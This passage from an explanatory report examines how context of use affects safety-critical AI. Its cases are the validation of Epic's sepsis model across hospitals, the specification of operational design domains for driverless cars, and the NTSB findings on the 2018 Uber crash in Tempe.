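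Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients arrive with than sepsis that develops in hospital. Most cases began in the emergency department at Emory and MetroHealth, but later at Michigan and Oregon, which are referral centres for complicated illness. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises an earlier study of the model at nine hospitals, which found the same pattern, with the model doing worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Dutta and colleagues found a similar difference between departments. For predicting sepsis within eight hours, the revised model's AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where almost every patient has abnormal readings.

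Hospitals also differ in what they record and when. The revised model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available, so Epic advises hospitals to disregard them. How often this happens depends on how quickly a hospital draws and processes blood. About 10% of sepsis patients at Emory and 30% at Michigan met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and without a blood count, so they had no usable score beforehand. Wong and colleagues left these patients out of their accuracy figures, which therefore overstate how many of Michigan's sepsis cases the model could catch.

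Michigan patients also received more scores, typically 93 compared with 11 at MetroHealth, largely because they stayed longer. Each score is another chance for a patient without sepsis to cross the threshold, which may account for some of Michigan's false alarms.

### Different definitions of sepsis

No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so researchers have to choose a rule for identifying cases. Epic used billing codes to develop its first version, and hospitals and departments differ in how they bill. It also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that this trains a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it, although they sometimes miss cases.

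Dutta and colleagues measured how much the choice of sepsis definition matters by applying three definitions to the same model and the same 198,494 encounters: Sepsis-3, which researchers commonly use and on which the hospitals had trained the model; SEP-1, which American hospitals use to report their quality of care; and the CDC's surveillance definition. There were 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, 2,366 under SEP-1 and 3,881 under the CDC's definition. The AUC was 0.89, 0.94 and 0.85 respectively. At a threshold chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms, 11.4% of alerts were correct under Sepsis-3, 6.8% under SEP-1 and 5.9% under the CDC's definition.

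The patients, wards and machines were the same for those results. A hospital that buys a model because of a Sepsis-3 figure and then judges it by SEP-1 will see the share of correct alerts fall by about two-fifths, and could easily mistakenly attribute the drop to its own patients.

### Alerts that come after treatment has begun

Kamran and colleagues used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan to test how the accuracy of the model's first version depended on which scores were counted. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also excluded scores from after a clinician had first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis).

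This is because the model's inputs included antibiotic orders and other signs of what clinicians already suspected. In 85% of sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. A model that raises its score when a doctor orders antibiotics will look accurate in a retrospective test but give the doctor no new information.

Some of the decline occurred because predicting earlier is harder, with less data available. To estimate how much, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. So perhaps 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop came from the harder task, and the rest from its reliance on clinicians' decisions.

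Changing which scores counted shifted the AUC by 0.40 within a single hospital, while moving the same version among the four health systems in the 2026 study shifted it by 0.19. Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's may therefore come from which scores each counted rather than from the change of hospital. This complicates the usual reading of the Epic case, that the model worked where Epic built it and failed when it moved. The first version may never have been much use before treatment began, even in the hospitals that supplied its data.

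The revised model does better on this test. Its AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at the four health systems when Wong and colleagues required it to predict sepsis before clinicians showed signs of recognising it. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found no fall in AUC for Sepsis-3 when they removed scores from after the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but a fall from 0.89 to 0.75 when they removed scores from after the first lactate order. Sepsis-3 depends on clinicians having ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a study that uses it will count a correct alert as a false alarm if nobody ever treats the patient's sepsis.

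### A screening system in Thai clinics

The sepsis model receives its data automatically, but Google's system for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can blind people with diabetes, needs a nurse to photograph the back of the patient's eye. Beede and colleagues (2020) studied its use in clinics in Thailand. Some rooms were too bright for good photographs, and the system rejected poor ones, so nurses had to retake them or refer the patient elsewhere. Slow internet connections delayed screening. Nurses also had to fit screening into a working day that each clinic organised differently.

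An accuracy test on stored photographs would not have revealed these problems, because the lighting, the connection and the workflow affect whether a usable photograph reaches the model. The refusal to grade was a sensible safety feature, but it also meant that patients made wasted journeys because a lamp was too dim or a window too bright. The missing blood counts at Michigan are a milder version of the same problem.

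### What local validation costs

A hospital can test a model silently by storing its scores without showing them to staff. Mass General Brigham did this from mid-March to the end of August 2024. This meant going five and a half months without alerts, writing database queries for three definitions of sepsis, and checking the queries against 35 patients' records. The delay would have harmed patients only if the alerts save lives, which is uncertain. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that Epic's model saves lives. It was a before-and-after comparison, and its result may simply reflect staff starting to diagnose milder cases.

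Small hospitals have a harder time evaluating the model because they see too few cases. The two critical access hospitals had 102 Sepsis-3 cases between them during the test. At about 51 cases per hospital, a measured sensitivity of 60% would have a margin of error of about ±13 percentage points, so neither hospital could tell a good model from a mediocre one.

Silent testing is also difficult once staff rely on a model. The four health systems in the 2026 study already used the first version for patient care, so they switched to the second and evaluated it while staff were using it. Its alerts may have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which would have helped patients qualify as sepsis cases and made the alerts look correct. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

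### What local recalibration costs

The easiest adjustment is to move the threshold, which lets a hospital choose between more false alarms and more missed cases. Copying another hospital's threshold would be a mistake, as the table shows. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases and Emory needed 37, so Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold. A hospital can also recalibrate the scores so that a score of 60 means a 60% risk, which it did not at Mass General Brigham. Neither adjustment changes the order in which the model ranks patients, so neither can improve the AUC.

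Retraining can change the ranking, but it needs far more data. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 encounters from five months of 2023, and its staff had to match each of the model's inputs to an entry in their own records. At the rate its critical access hospitals saw patients, one of them would take about twenty years to collect that many encounters. A small hospital might manage with less data, or it might use a model trained across a larger group of hospitals, as these two did, but that model would again be fitted mostly to other hospitals' patients.

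It is unclear how much of the second version's improvement comes from local training. Epic also changed the type of model and addressed criticisms of the first version's methods. All four health systems had trained the new version locally, so Wong and colleagues could not say how it performs without local training. Even with local training, the AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Local training also gives each hospital a slightly different model, so validation at one hospital is weaker evidence of how well the alarm will work at another.

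### What monitoring costs

Patients, staff and record-keeping change, so a hospital has to keep revalidating the model. Dutta and colleagues recalculated its accuracy every week and found no decline, though five and a half months is a short time to look for one. The whole system had about 240 cases of Sepsis-3 a week, but each critical access hospital had only about two, so each would need many months to distinguish a decline from chance.

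Counting alerts is easier than measuring accuracy, because nobody has to establish who had sepsis. But Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the first version of the model ranked patients with Covid-19 about as well as other patients, despite a large difference in the number of alerts. A sudden rise in alerts is a reason to recheck the model, and it immediately adds to the staff's workload whether or not the model's accuracy has changed.

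## The operational design domain of a driverless car

Car makers describe a driverless car's context of use in its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions they designed the car for. Unlike a sepsis alarm, which stays in the hospital that installed it, a car can drive out of its context of use. An ODD therefore has to define a boundary, and the car or its operator has to detect when the car reaches it.

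### How developers write the domain down

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from *J3016* (2021), a vocabulary for automated driving from the engineering association SAE International. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions in which a system is "specifically designed to function", including restrictions on place, weather and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. One of its examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. The joint international edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), has the status "International Standard to be revised", so the wording may change.

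The same vocabulary defines the levels of driving automation. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while a driver supervises it. At Level 3, it does all the driving within its ODD, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, needs no such person within its ODD. A Level 5 system can drive wherever a typical driver could.

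A driving automation level means little without the operational design domain (ODD). SAE International points out that airport shuttles have operated at Level 4 for decades, on fixed courses behind physical barriers. A Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather must handle much harder conditions. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it intended the system to do, because no set of tests could establish the level conclusively. The manufacturer may also set the ODD for business reasons, such as revenue, so an ODD does not necessarily show the limits of the technology.

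ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) lists attributes for describing an ODD under three headings. *Scenery* covers everything that stays in place, including roads, junctions, signs, traffic lights, movable bridges and temporary road layouts. *Environmental conditions* cover weather, particles in the air, light and data connections. *Dynamic elements* are the other road users and the car itself. Each heading has subdivisions, so a developer can specify, for example, the type, geometry, lanes, edges and surface of the road.

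In April 2025, ASAM, an association that publishes standards for vehicle development and testing, released the first version of OpenODD, a computer-readable format for operational design domains (ASAM, 2025). A developer writes rules that include or exclude conditions, either in a spreadsheet or in YAML, a plain-text format for structured data. Other software can then translate the rules between formats or use them to choose test scenarios. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains* (2025) has a similar aim but uses a different language, Pkl, and links each test to the operating conditions it covers.

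The *target operational domain* is the set of conditions in the place where an operator wants to use the car, and the *current operational domain* is the set of conditions around the car at a given moment. If it snows in a city and the ODD excludes snow, the operator needs a plan for it. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, blames many misunderstandings about ODDs on ambiguous definitions and on the earlier lack of a term for the operational domain itself.

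ISO concedes that "in all practical cases, an ODD definition will not be exhaustive enough" to cover everything that occurs in the target domain. ASAM nevertheless wants an ODD definition to remain valid for the vehicle's whole lifetime, which is difficult in an open context. For example, a developer who listed road users in 2015 would probably have left out rental e-scooters, which appeared on many city streets a few years later.

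### An ODD for a city robotaxi

The table shows a small ODD for an imaginary robotaxi, arranged under ISO's headings. The last column lists situations that satisfy every condition but that the developer may not have considered.

| Heading | Conditions in the ODD | A situation inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Mapped city streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h; no level crossings | Workers have moved a lane since the last map update |
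| Environmental conditions | Day or night; rain up to 10 mm an hour; visibility of at least 100 m; air temperature above 3 °C | The sun is low and directly behind a traffic light |
| Dynamic elements | Cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians; own speed up to 50 km/h | A passer-by is directing traffic round an injured cyclist |

The numbers make the statement testable, because engineers don't have to agree on what counts as "light rain" to see that 12 mm an hour exceeds the limit of 10. A program that receives a reading of 12 can report that the car is outside its ODD, even if the other conditions hold, because SAE International expects a system to work as designed only when every variable meets its criterion.

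However, separate limits do not restrict combinations of conditions. The robotaxi may drive at 50 km/h at night, in 9 mm of rain an hour, with visibility of 101 m, even though it is only just inside most of its limits. ISO's format allows conditional rules, so the developer could reduce the maximum speed to 30 km/h in heavy rain at night, but would first have to know that the combination is dangerous.

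The ODD also includes cyclists without describing what they might do. ISO 34503 puts the behaviour of other road users in test scenarios. Under the standard, testers turn the ODD into a set of scenes, add behaviours from a library and compare the result with the ODD to see how much of it they have covered. They can learn from this comparison that nobody has tested cyclists in the rain, but not that cyclists do something the library lacks.

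### Defining the context across several companies

Few cars come from a single company. A supplier may build the cameras and the software that recognises pedestrians, while the car maker decides where customers will drive. For *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 people about how they define the context for such systems. Seven worked for suppliers in Sweden and the United States, and four for car makers in Sweden, China and Japan. The other two came from a Japanese automotive research company and the Swedish Transport Administration. The researchers grouped the answers into themes, presented the themes to four of the interviewees, and kept those that a majority endorsed.

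All 13 accepted SAE's definition of an ODD, but most considered it incomplete. They wanted it to include the state of the vehicle's own sensors and the behaviour of the driver, who might be distracted or drunk. Most also wanted a description of a wider domain, beyond the ODD, in which the system would work less well but still safely.

One interviewee started from a use case, explored the context in which it would occur and derived the operational design domain (ODD) from that context. Another started from an ODD, chose the use cases that fitted it and then revised both repeatedly. The order matters for a trained model because the chosen context determines which data the developers collect.

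Some difficulties concerned language. Nobody had settled what "good weather conditions" meant, and different car makers, or even teams within one company, used "ODD" for different things. Others concerned the division of work. The engineers who wrote the software often had no part in defining its context, and they could misread a text by someone they had never met. Colleagues did not always record which statements about the context were assumptions, so an engineer might treat a guess, such as that some measured quantity changes linearly, as an established fact.

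The interviewees also had no accepted way to argue that an ODD was complete, and thought it impossible to list every scenario in it. Heyn and colleagues report that developers respond by starting with a very restricted ODD and enlarging it in small steps, after showing that each is safe. This is cautious, but it can slow development and leave customers with a system that won't operate in conditions it could have handled.

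The study is small, and most of its evidence comes from one supplier, so it can't show how common these problems are. It also predates ISO 34503 and OpenODD, which address the complaint about missing standards. They should reduce the disputes over "good weather", but a supplier can't use them to find out which assumptions a car maker forgot to write down. ISO's concession suggests that completeness will remain a problem.

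### Why a driverless car is flexible by default

The makers of many products can choose whether to design for flexibility. A payroll program will not produce correct payslips for a country whose tax table it lacks, for example, and its makers can decline to add that table. The makers of a driverless car have less choice, because the car will meet situations outside its specification and will do something in each of them while people are nearby. The car is therefore flexible by default, though in a looser sense than the 2011 standard's definition, because it may behave dangerously in those situations.

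There are several reasons for this. The car can leave its domain, since its engine and wheels work just as well outside it. Where a human driver switches the system on, as with Tesla's driver assistance, the driver may also use it on roads outside its ODD. The car's software, like the classifier that labels a lorry as a cat or a dog, produces an output for almost any input. A developer can add a rule that makes the software refuse, but a car travelling at 50 km/h must still be steered or stopped, and braking has consequences too. Finally, other people inside the domain act without regard to the ODD.

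Leaving the ODD and meeting something unlisted inside it are different problems. When fog reduces visibility to 60 m, the robotaxi has left its ODD because one of the written conditions no longer holds. When someone wheels a piano across a permitted street on a clear afternoon, all the conditions still hold. A geofence, a boundary drawn on the car's map, can keep the car on permitted streets but doesn't help it handle unlisted obstacles there, such as the piano.

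SAE International gives two examples of the latter problem, in which the vehicle does the driving but needs a person to interpret the situation. In the first, a Level 4 vehicle comes across unannounced roadworks within its ODD, and a person at a remote centre sends it a new path around them. In the second, the vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through its cameras, sees an empty bag and tells it to drive on.

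If the ODD is the specification, a failure at those roadworks is a failure of completeness, because the roadworks were within the ODD. But the manufacturer could not have tested every layout that a contractor might leave in the street. The ODD describes the context in broad attributes, so the specification covers an unlimited number of situations, and completeness becomes as hard to establish as flexibility. ISO 21448, a safety standard for hazards that occur without a malfunction, deals with such unknown situations.

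General rules may let a car handle situations that nobody listed. If it slows down when it is unsure, keeps its distance and never drives into a solid object, it may cope with the piano, a sofa or a runaway pram. People also depend on such rules to drive. But the rules work only if the car recognises that the object is solid or the scene is uncertain. As the empty bag shows, a car that stops for everything it cannot identify will also often stop unnecessarily.

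### Closed sites

Restricting the context of use has worked well in some places. Heyn and colleagues write that the current answer to safety concerns is to keep the context very limited, for instance to factory sites, harbours or mines. Airport shuttles are even more restricted. They run on tracks, barriers keep people out, and the builders can protect them from the weather.

Two of the arguments for flexibility by default also apply to a driverless lorry in a mine, because it can leave its route and its software responds to any input. The remaining argument is much weaker there, because the mine's owner can decide who enters, train them, give them high-visibility clothing, tell them to keep off the haul road, and ban any new type of vehicle that causes trouble. A city council can restrict some vehicles, but it cannot require every pedestrian to have safety training.

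So the argument depends mainly on the freedom of other people, and it applies to open roads rather than to automated vehicles in general. A closed site is manageable because its owner has authority over what happens inside the fence. A geofence round a city centre keeps the robotaxi in but gives its operator no authority over anyone else there.

Operators' control also varies among closed sites. A port operator can check everyone at the gate. A farmer can confine a robot tractor to a field, but may not be able to keep out walkers, dogs or deer. Even a well-run mine has rockfalls and flooded roads, although its owner can stop all the traffic while someone clears them.

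One of SAE International's examples is a driverless lorry that collects parts from a sea port and delivers them to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Its operational design domain (ODD) is limited to daytime driving within the port and along a prescribed route. The fixed route helps the developers considerably because they can study every junction in advance. If the route uses public roads outside the port, they still can't control who else will be at those junctions.

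Developers hope to apply what they learn on closed sites to more open ones. Heyn and colleagues warn that the number of possible situations grows enormously as the context widens, and that methods developed for limited contexts may not capture them. A good record in a mine is evidence that the brakes, sensors and maps work, but much weaker evidence that the software can predict what a child with a football will do.

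### Linking conditions to behaviour

The robotaxi's ODD also fails to connect its required air temperature, above 3 °C, with the car's behaviour. A structured ODD describes attributes of the car's surroundings, but not how a change in one of them affects what the car can do safely.

Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that a car must detect changes in its surroundings and also work out what they mean for safe driving, for example when visibility gets worse or road conditions go beyond the limits its developers tested. A system that has learned to predict how a scene will develop may not represent the assumptions its safety depends on.

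*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a kind of model that combines fixed constraints, probabilities and causes, and would make these connections explicit. A structural causal model contains a set of variables and, for each one, an equation that calculates its value from its direct causes, usually with a random term for everything left out. To find the effect of changing a variable, an engineer replaces its equation with a chosen value and recalculates everything that depends on it.

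Road friction is a good example. The coefficient of friction, μ, measures how well tyres grip the road. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) treats friction as reduced when μ is 0.4 or less, and includes rain or snow and temperature among its causes. Friction and speed together determine how far a car travels before it stops:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2 × μ × g)

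Here v is the speed in metres per second, t is the delay before the brakes act, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The table uses assumed values of μ for different surfaces and a delay of half a second. The last column gives the highest speed at which the car could stop within 30 m, assuming a parked van blocks its view beyond that distance.

| Surface | μ | Stopping distance from 50 km/h | Highest speed for stopping within 30 m |
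|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.8 | 19 m | 65 km/h |
| Slippery wet road | 0.4 | 32 m | 49 km/h |
| Packed snow | 0.2 | 56 m | 36 km/h |
| Ice | 0.1 | 105 m | 26 km/h |

The model explains why the ODD has a temperature limit, because cold can cause ice, which lowers μ and lengthens the stopping distance. It also lets the developer limit speed instead of forbidding the condition. Considering braking alone, the robotaxi could continue on packed snow at 36 km/h or less. Such a rule would describe the wider domain of reduced but safe performance that most of Heyn's interviewees wanted.

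Engineers can also use a causal model to compare safety measures. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* considers excluding certain rain and temperature conditions from the ODD, which acts on the causes of low friction. It also considers requiring the car to always stay at least 5 m from other road users. This rule does not change the friction, but on average it reduces how urgently the car has to brake or steer. The rule also makes the car keep an unnecessary distance from parked vehicles.

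Predictions from past driving records can be wrong if they ignore causes. Suppose a fleet's cars always drive at 50 km/h on dry roads and 20 km/h on ice. By the formula above, they stop in about 19.2 m on dry roads and 18.5 m on ice. A program that learned only the pattern in these records would associate ice with slightly shorter stops. If an engineer then let the cars drive at 50 km/h on ice, their stopping distance would rise to 105 m. The causal model predicts this increase even if no car has ever driven at that speed on ice.

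Zou and colleagues illustrate their method with hazard analysis and safety requirements for automated driving, and also propose it for monitoring a car in use. The illustration shows how engineers could apply the method, but not whether it prevents crashes. The braking example is also unusually easy because physicists worked out the equation long ago. Nobody has a comparable equation for how a teenager on a bicycle responds to a car that hesitates. The model also contains only the causes someone has put into it. If nobody includes spilled diesel, the model will predict good grip on a warm, dry road even when diesel has just made it slippery.

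### Detecting an exit and stopping safely

ISO 34503 excludes requirements for monitoring ODD attributes from its scope, so a manufacturer could follow the standard when writing an ODD for a car that has no means of checking whether it is within that ODD.

Suppose the robotaxi drives into fog. It estimates its current operational domain from its cameras and other sensors, its position on the map, the clock and any weather reports it receives. It then compares each estimated condition with the ODD. Visibility is 80 m and the ODD requires at least 100 m, so the car is outside its ODD.

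The system must then assess whether the change will last. Under SAE International's definition, a brief change in conditions does not necessarily take the car outside its ODD, and the system determines when a fallback is necessary. SAE describes a Level 3 car whose ODD requires visible lane markings. When the markings disappear for a short stretch, the car uses its map or follows the vehicle in front. When they later disappear for longer, it asks the person to take over.

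At 50 km/h the robotaxi covers about 14 m a second, so if it waits 30 seconds to see whether the fog clears, it will drive more than 400 m outside its ODD. But if it reacts immediately, it may stop for every cloud of steam from a manhole.

Once the system detects that it cannot continue, it begins the fallback. A Level 3 system prompts the person to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. A Level 4 system must complete the fallback without human help. ISO calls the Level 4 response a *minimal risk manoeuvre*. It ends in a *minimal risk condition*, which SAE defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

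Depending on the situation, the robotaxi might stop in its lane, pull over or return to its depot. Its developers have to compare the risks of continuing, leaving the road and stopping where it is. In fog, a car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind, while one that continues to a lay-by may hit something in front. Once stopped at the roadside, the car can switch on its hazard lights, turn off the motor and call for help.

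SAE International treats ordinary driving, the fallback and the stopped condition separately, since a system that drives well may not be able to stop safely in every situation. A Level 4 fallback requires a working driving system. If a complete power failure disables that system, a simpler vehicle function may bring the car to a controlled stop wherever it is.

SAE also allows the car to operate temporarily outside its ODD during the fallback. In this example it has to, because the fog surrounds it before the manoeuvre starts. The car must drive safely in fog, if only for a few hundred metres, although its developers did not design its normal service for fog. They have to build in this flexibility deliberately and test it. ISO therefore recommends test scenarios inside the ODD, outside it and at its boundary.

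Some exits are easier to manage because the edge of the map and the time of sunset are known in advance. The car can choose a route that stays inside the geofence or finish its last trip before dark, so it may never need the emergency manoeuvre for these conditions.

### Conditions the car cannot sense

The procedure starts with a measurement, and some conditions are hard to measure from a moving car. A car can estimate friction well when it brakes or accelerates hard enough for its tyres to start slipping, but by then it is already on the ice. Developers therefore often have to use a proxy that the car can measure, such as air temperature.

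The substitute can be wrong in both directions. Suppose the robotaxi's city has 2,000 hours of service in a winter. The air is at or below 3 °C for 400 of them, and the streets are icy for 60 of those 400. A burst pipe or a cold bridge also produces ice during 5 of the warmer hours. The temperature rule would stop the service for 340 hours without ice and allow it during 5 hours with ice. Raising the limit to 5 °C might stop the service during some of those 5 hours, but it would also cancel many more safe trips.

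A roadside weather station or another car that has just skidded can report the ice before the robotaxi arrives. This requires the station or other car to have been in the right place. It also requires a data connection, which is one reason ISO lists connectivity among its environmental conditions.

A sensor may also fail in the condition it is supposed to detect. In fog, a camera may show an empty grey road, and the software has to determine whether the road is empty or hidden by the fog. Comparing the camera with a radar helps if they disagree, but an engineer then needs a rule for deciding which to trust.

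An unlisted situation inside the ODD is harder still, because the car can measure visibility, rain, temperature and position perfectly and find them all within their limits, so that nothing triggers a fallback. The car needs some other warning, such as one from the detectors for unfamiliar inputs that Hodge and colleagues reviewed. Remote assistance does not remove this difficulty. In SAE's examples, the remote assistant can help because the car stops or reports that it cannot proceed. If the car had mistaken a solid object for an empty bag, it would have driven on without requesting help.

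## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 m away, and tracked her until the car hit her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed those seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

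### A road and conditions the car was meant for

The car was inside its operational design domain, the conditions in which Uber allowed it to drive itself. Uber limited self-driving to routes it had already mapped, on urban and rural roads other than highways, at up to 45 mph. It ruled out heavy rain and snow but, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, expressly permitted driving at night. On the evening of the crash, the road was dry and lit by street lights, and the car approached at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Uber's test cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times.

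Herzberg's crossing was not unusual either. She was about 116 m from the nearest crosswalk, and signs told pedestrians not to cross, but the median also had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice-chairman, pointed out that over 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections and away from crosswalks. Uber's operators routinely met people crossing this way, and their training included motorised dummies that did the same, but the software did not account for such crossings.

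### How the software predicted her path

The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then assigned the object a typical goal, such as travelling along its lane, and combined this with the object's previous positions to predict a path. If the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions and treated the object as new.

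The software assigned no goal to objects classified as "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it might still predict a crossing from a person's movement if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

The table shows what the software made of Herzberg, based on the NTSB's timeline.

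| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car's own |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
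| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her classification it discarded the record of her sideways movement. Even when a classification lasted long enough for the software to record some movement, it predicted she would travel along the left lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, she was too far into the lane for that, and the software detected an emergency.

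### Why the car did not brake at once

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then held back the brakes for one second, a delay the NTSB calls action suppression, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

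After the pause, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the pause began. Stopping in that distance from 43 mph required a deceleration of about 8.4 m/s². The brakes could achieve about 9 m/s² on that road, which was just enough in principle, but the software limited deceleration to 7 m/s².

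Braking at 7 m/s² would still have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph if the car had reached that deceleration immediately. But Uber limited how fast braking could change, so the car would have taken up to 1.4 seconds to reach it and would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. Removing the pause would have achieved little unless Uber had also raised that limit.

The car was a Volvo XC90 with its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing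 a bicycle. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

### Faults in the specification and in performance

ISO 21448 would call the missing provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk a specification insufficiency, and the unstable classification a performance insufficiency. Uber wanted the software to recognise pedestrians, but it failed to recognise Herzberg. The software worked as designed when it discarded her previous positions, predicted that an unknown object would stay still, and did not brake when braking could only soften the impact. These design choices were also faults in the specification, and would have been wherever she had crossed.

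The NTSB is somewhat inconsistent about how the missing provision and the wrong classification were related. In one passage it says the software failed to classify her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. Elsewhere it says the software could identify pedestrians but would not predict that they would cross there, and it lists the wrong classification as a separate problem. If the software used the location to classify her, correcting the specification might have improved the classification too.

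### The operator and the company

Uber relied on a human operator to catch the software's mistakes. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

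The National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs.

The operator's inattention was foreseeable, because people monitor automation badly, especially when it rarely fails. This operator had completed the route 73 times. Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, but it seldom checked the video from its in-car cameras. About five months before the crash, it had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one, while other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

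A context of use includes its users, so Uber's safety argument depended on an attentive operator as much as on a mapped road. The NTSB expects software under development to fail, so it concentrated on the safeguards around the software. In a car with no operator, the software's faults would have been enough to kill Herzberg.

### What a longer list of contexts would have caught

Specifying that pedestrians may cross away from a crosswalk might not have been enough to save Herzberg. The software assigned goals to objects according to their classification, so it would have assigned the goal of crossing the road only to an object it had classified as a pedestrian.

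A list can only help if the people who write and test the software use it, so the addition would have been more useful as a test. If Uber had sent a dummy with a bicycle across a closed track at night, its engineers might have seen the software change its classifications, discard the previous positions and leave the brakes off. Thinking of this test didn't require unusual foresight, since Uber already used dummies to train its operators.

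The engineers might then have fixed only that one case, perhaps by adding pictures of people with bicycles to the training data. The software would have recognised Herzberg, but it might still have kept reclassifying someone pushing a wheelchair or a market stall, and lost track of their movement in the same way. A longer list could also have included an operator looking at a phone, which would have been a reason to keep the second operator or monitor the first.

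### A rule that needs no classification

A car could instead brake for any object whose path is likely to meet its own, whatever the object is. It would estimate the object's speed and direction from a record of its positions. Raj Rajkumar, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told KJZZ (2018), an Arizona broadcaster, that the software should have predicted a collision with this "obstacle" earlier.

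The NTSB's measurements give a rough idea of whether such a rule would have worked. When the car first detected Herzberg, she was about 3 m from the median kerb. At 3.9 seconds before impact she had just entered the left lane, about 6 m from the kerb, so she was walking at roughly 1.8 m/s. At that speed she would cross the 4.1 m lane in about 2.3 seconds and enter the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before the car arrived. The software detected her partly in that lane 1.5 seconds before impact.

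The car was 74 m away when she entered the left lane. It could have stopped in that distance by braking steadily at 2.7 m/s², less than half Uber's limit. Live sensor data are messier than an investigator's reconstruction, so the car might have needed longer to estimate her path, but it could have started slowing gently while it gathered more evidence.

The rule would still depend on perception, because the car has to recognise that an object is solid and is the same one it detected a moment ago. The rule also can't predict the path of a child hidden behind a parked van. For the rule to have worked in Tempe, the software would have had to prioritise Herzberg's measured movement over the usual behaviour of a vehicle or bicycle.

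The main objection is that paths constantly converge in ordinary traffic. A car approaching a stop sign on a side street is on a converging path until it brakes, and so is a pedestrian walking towards the kerb. A driverless car that braked hard for all of them would be unpleasant to ride in and might cause crashes. Other vehicles ran into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, although the NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed unnecessary braking.

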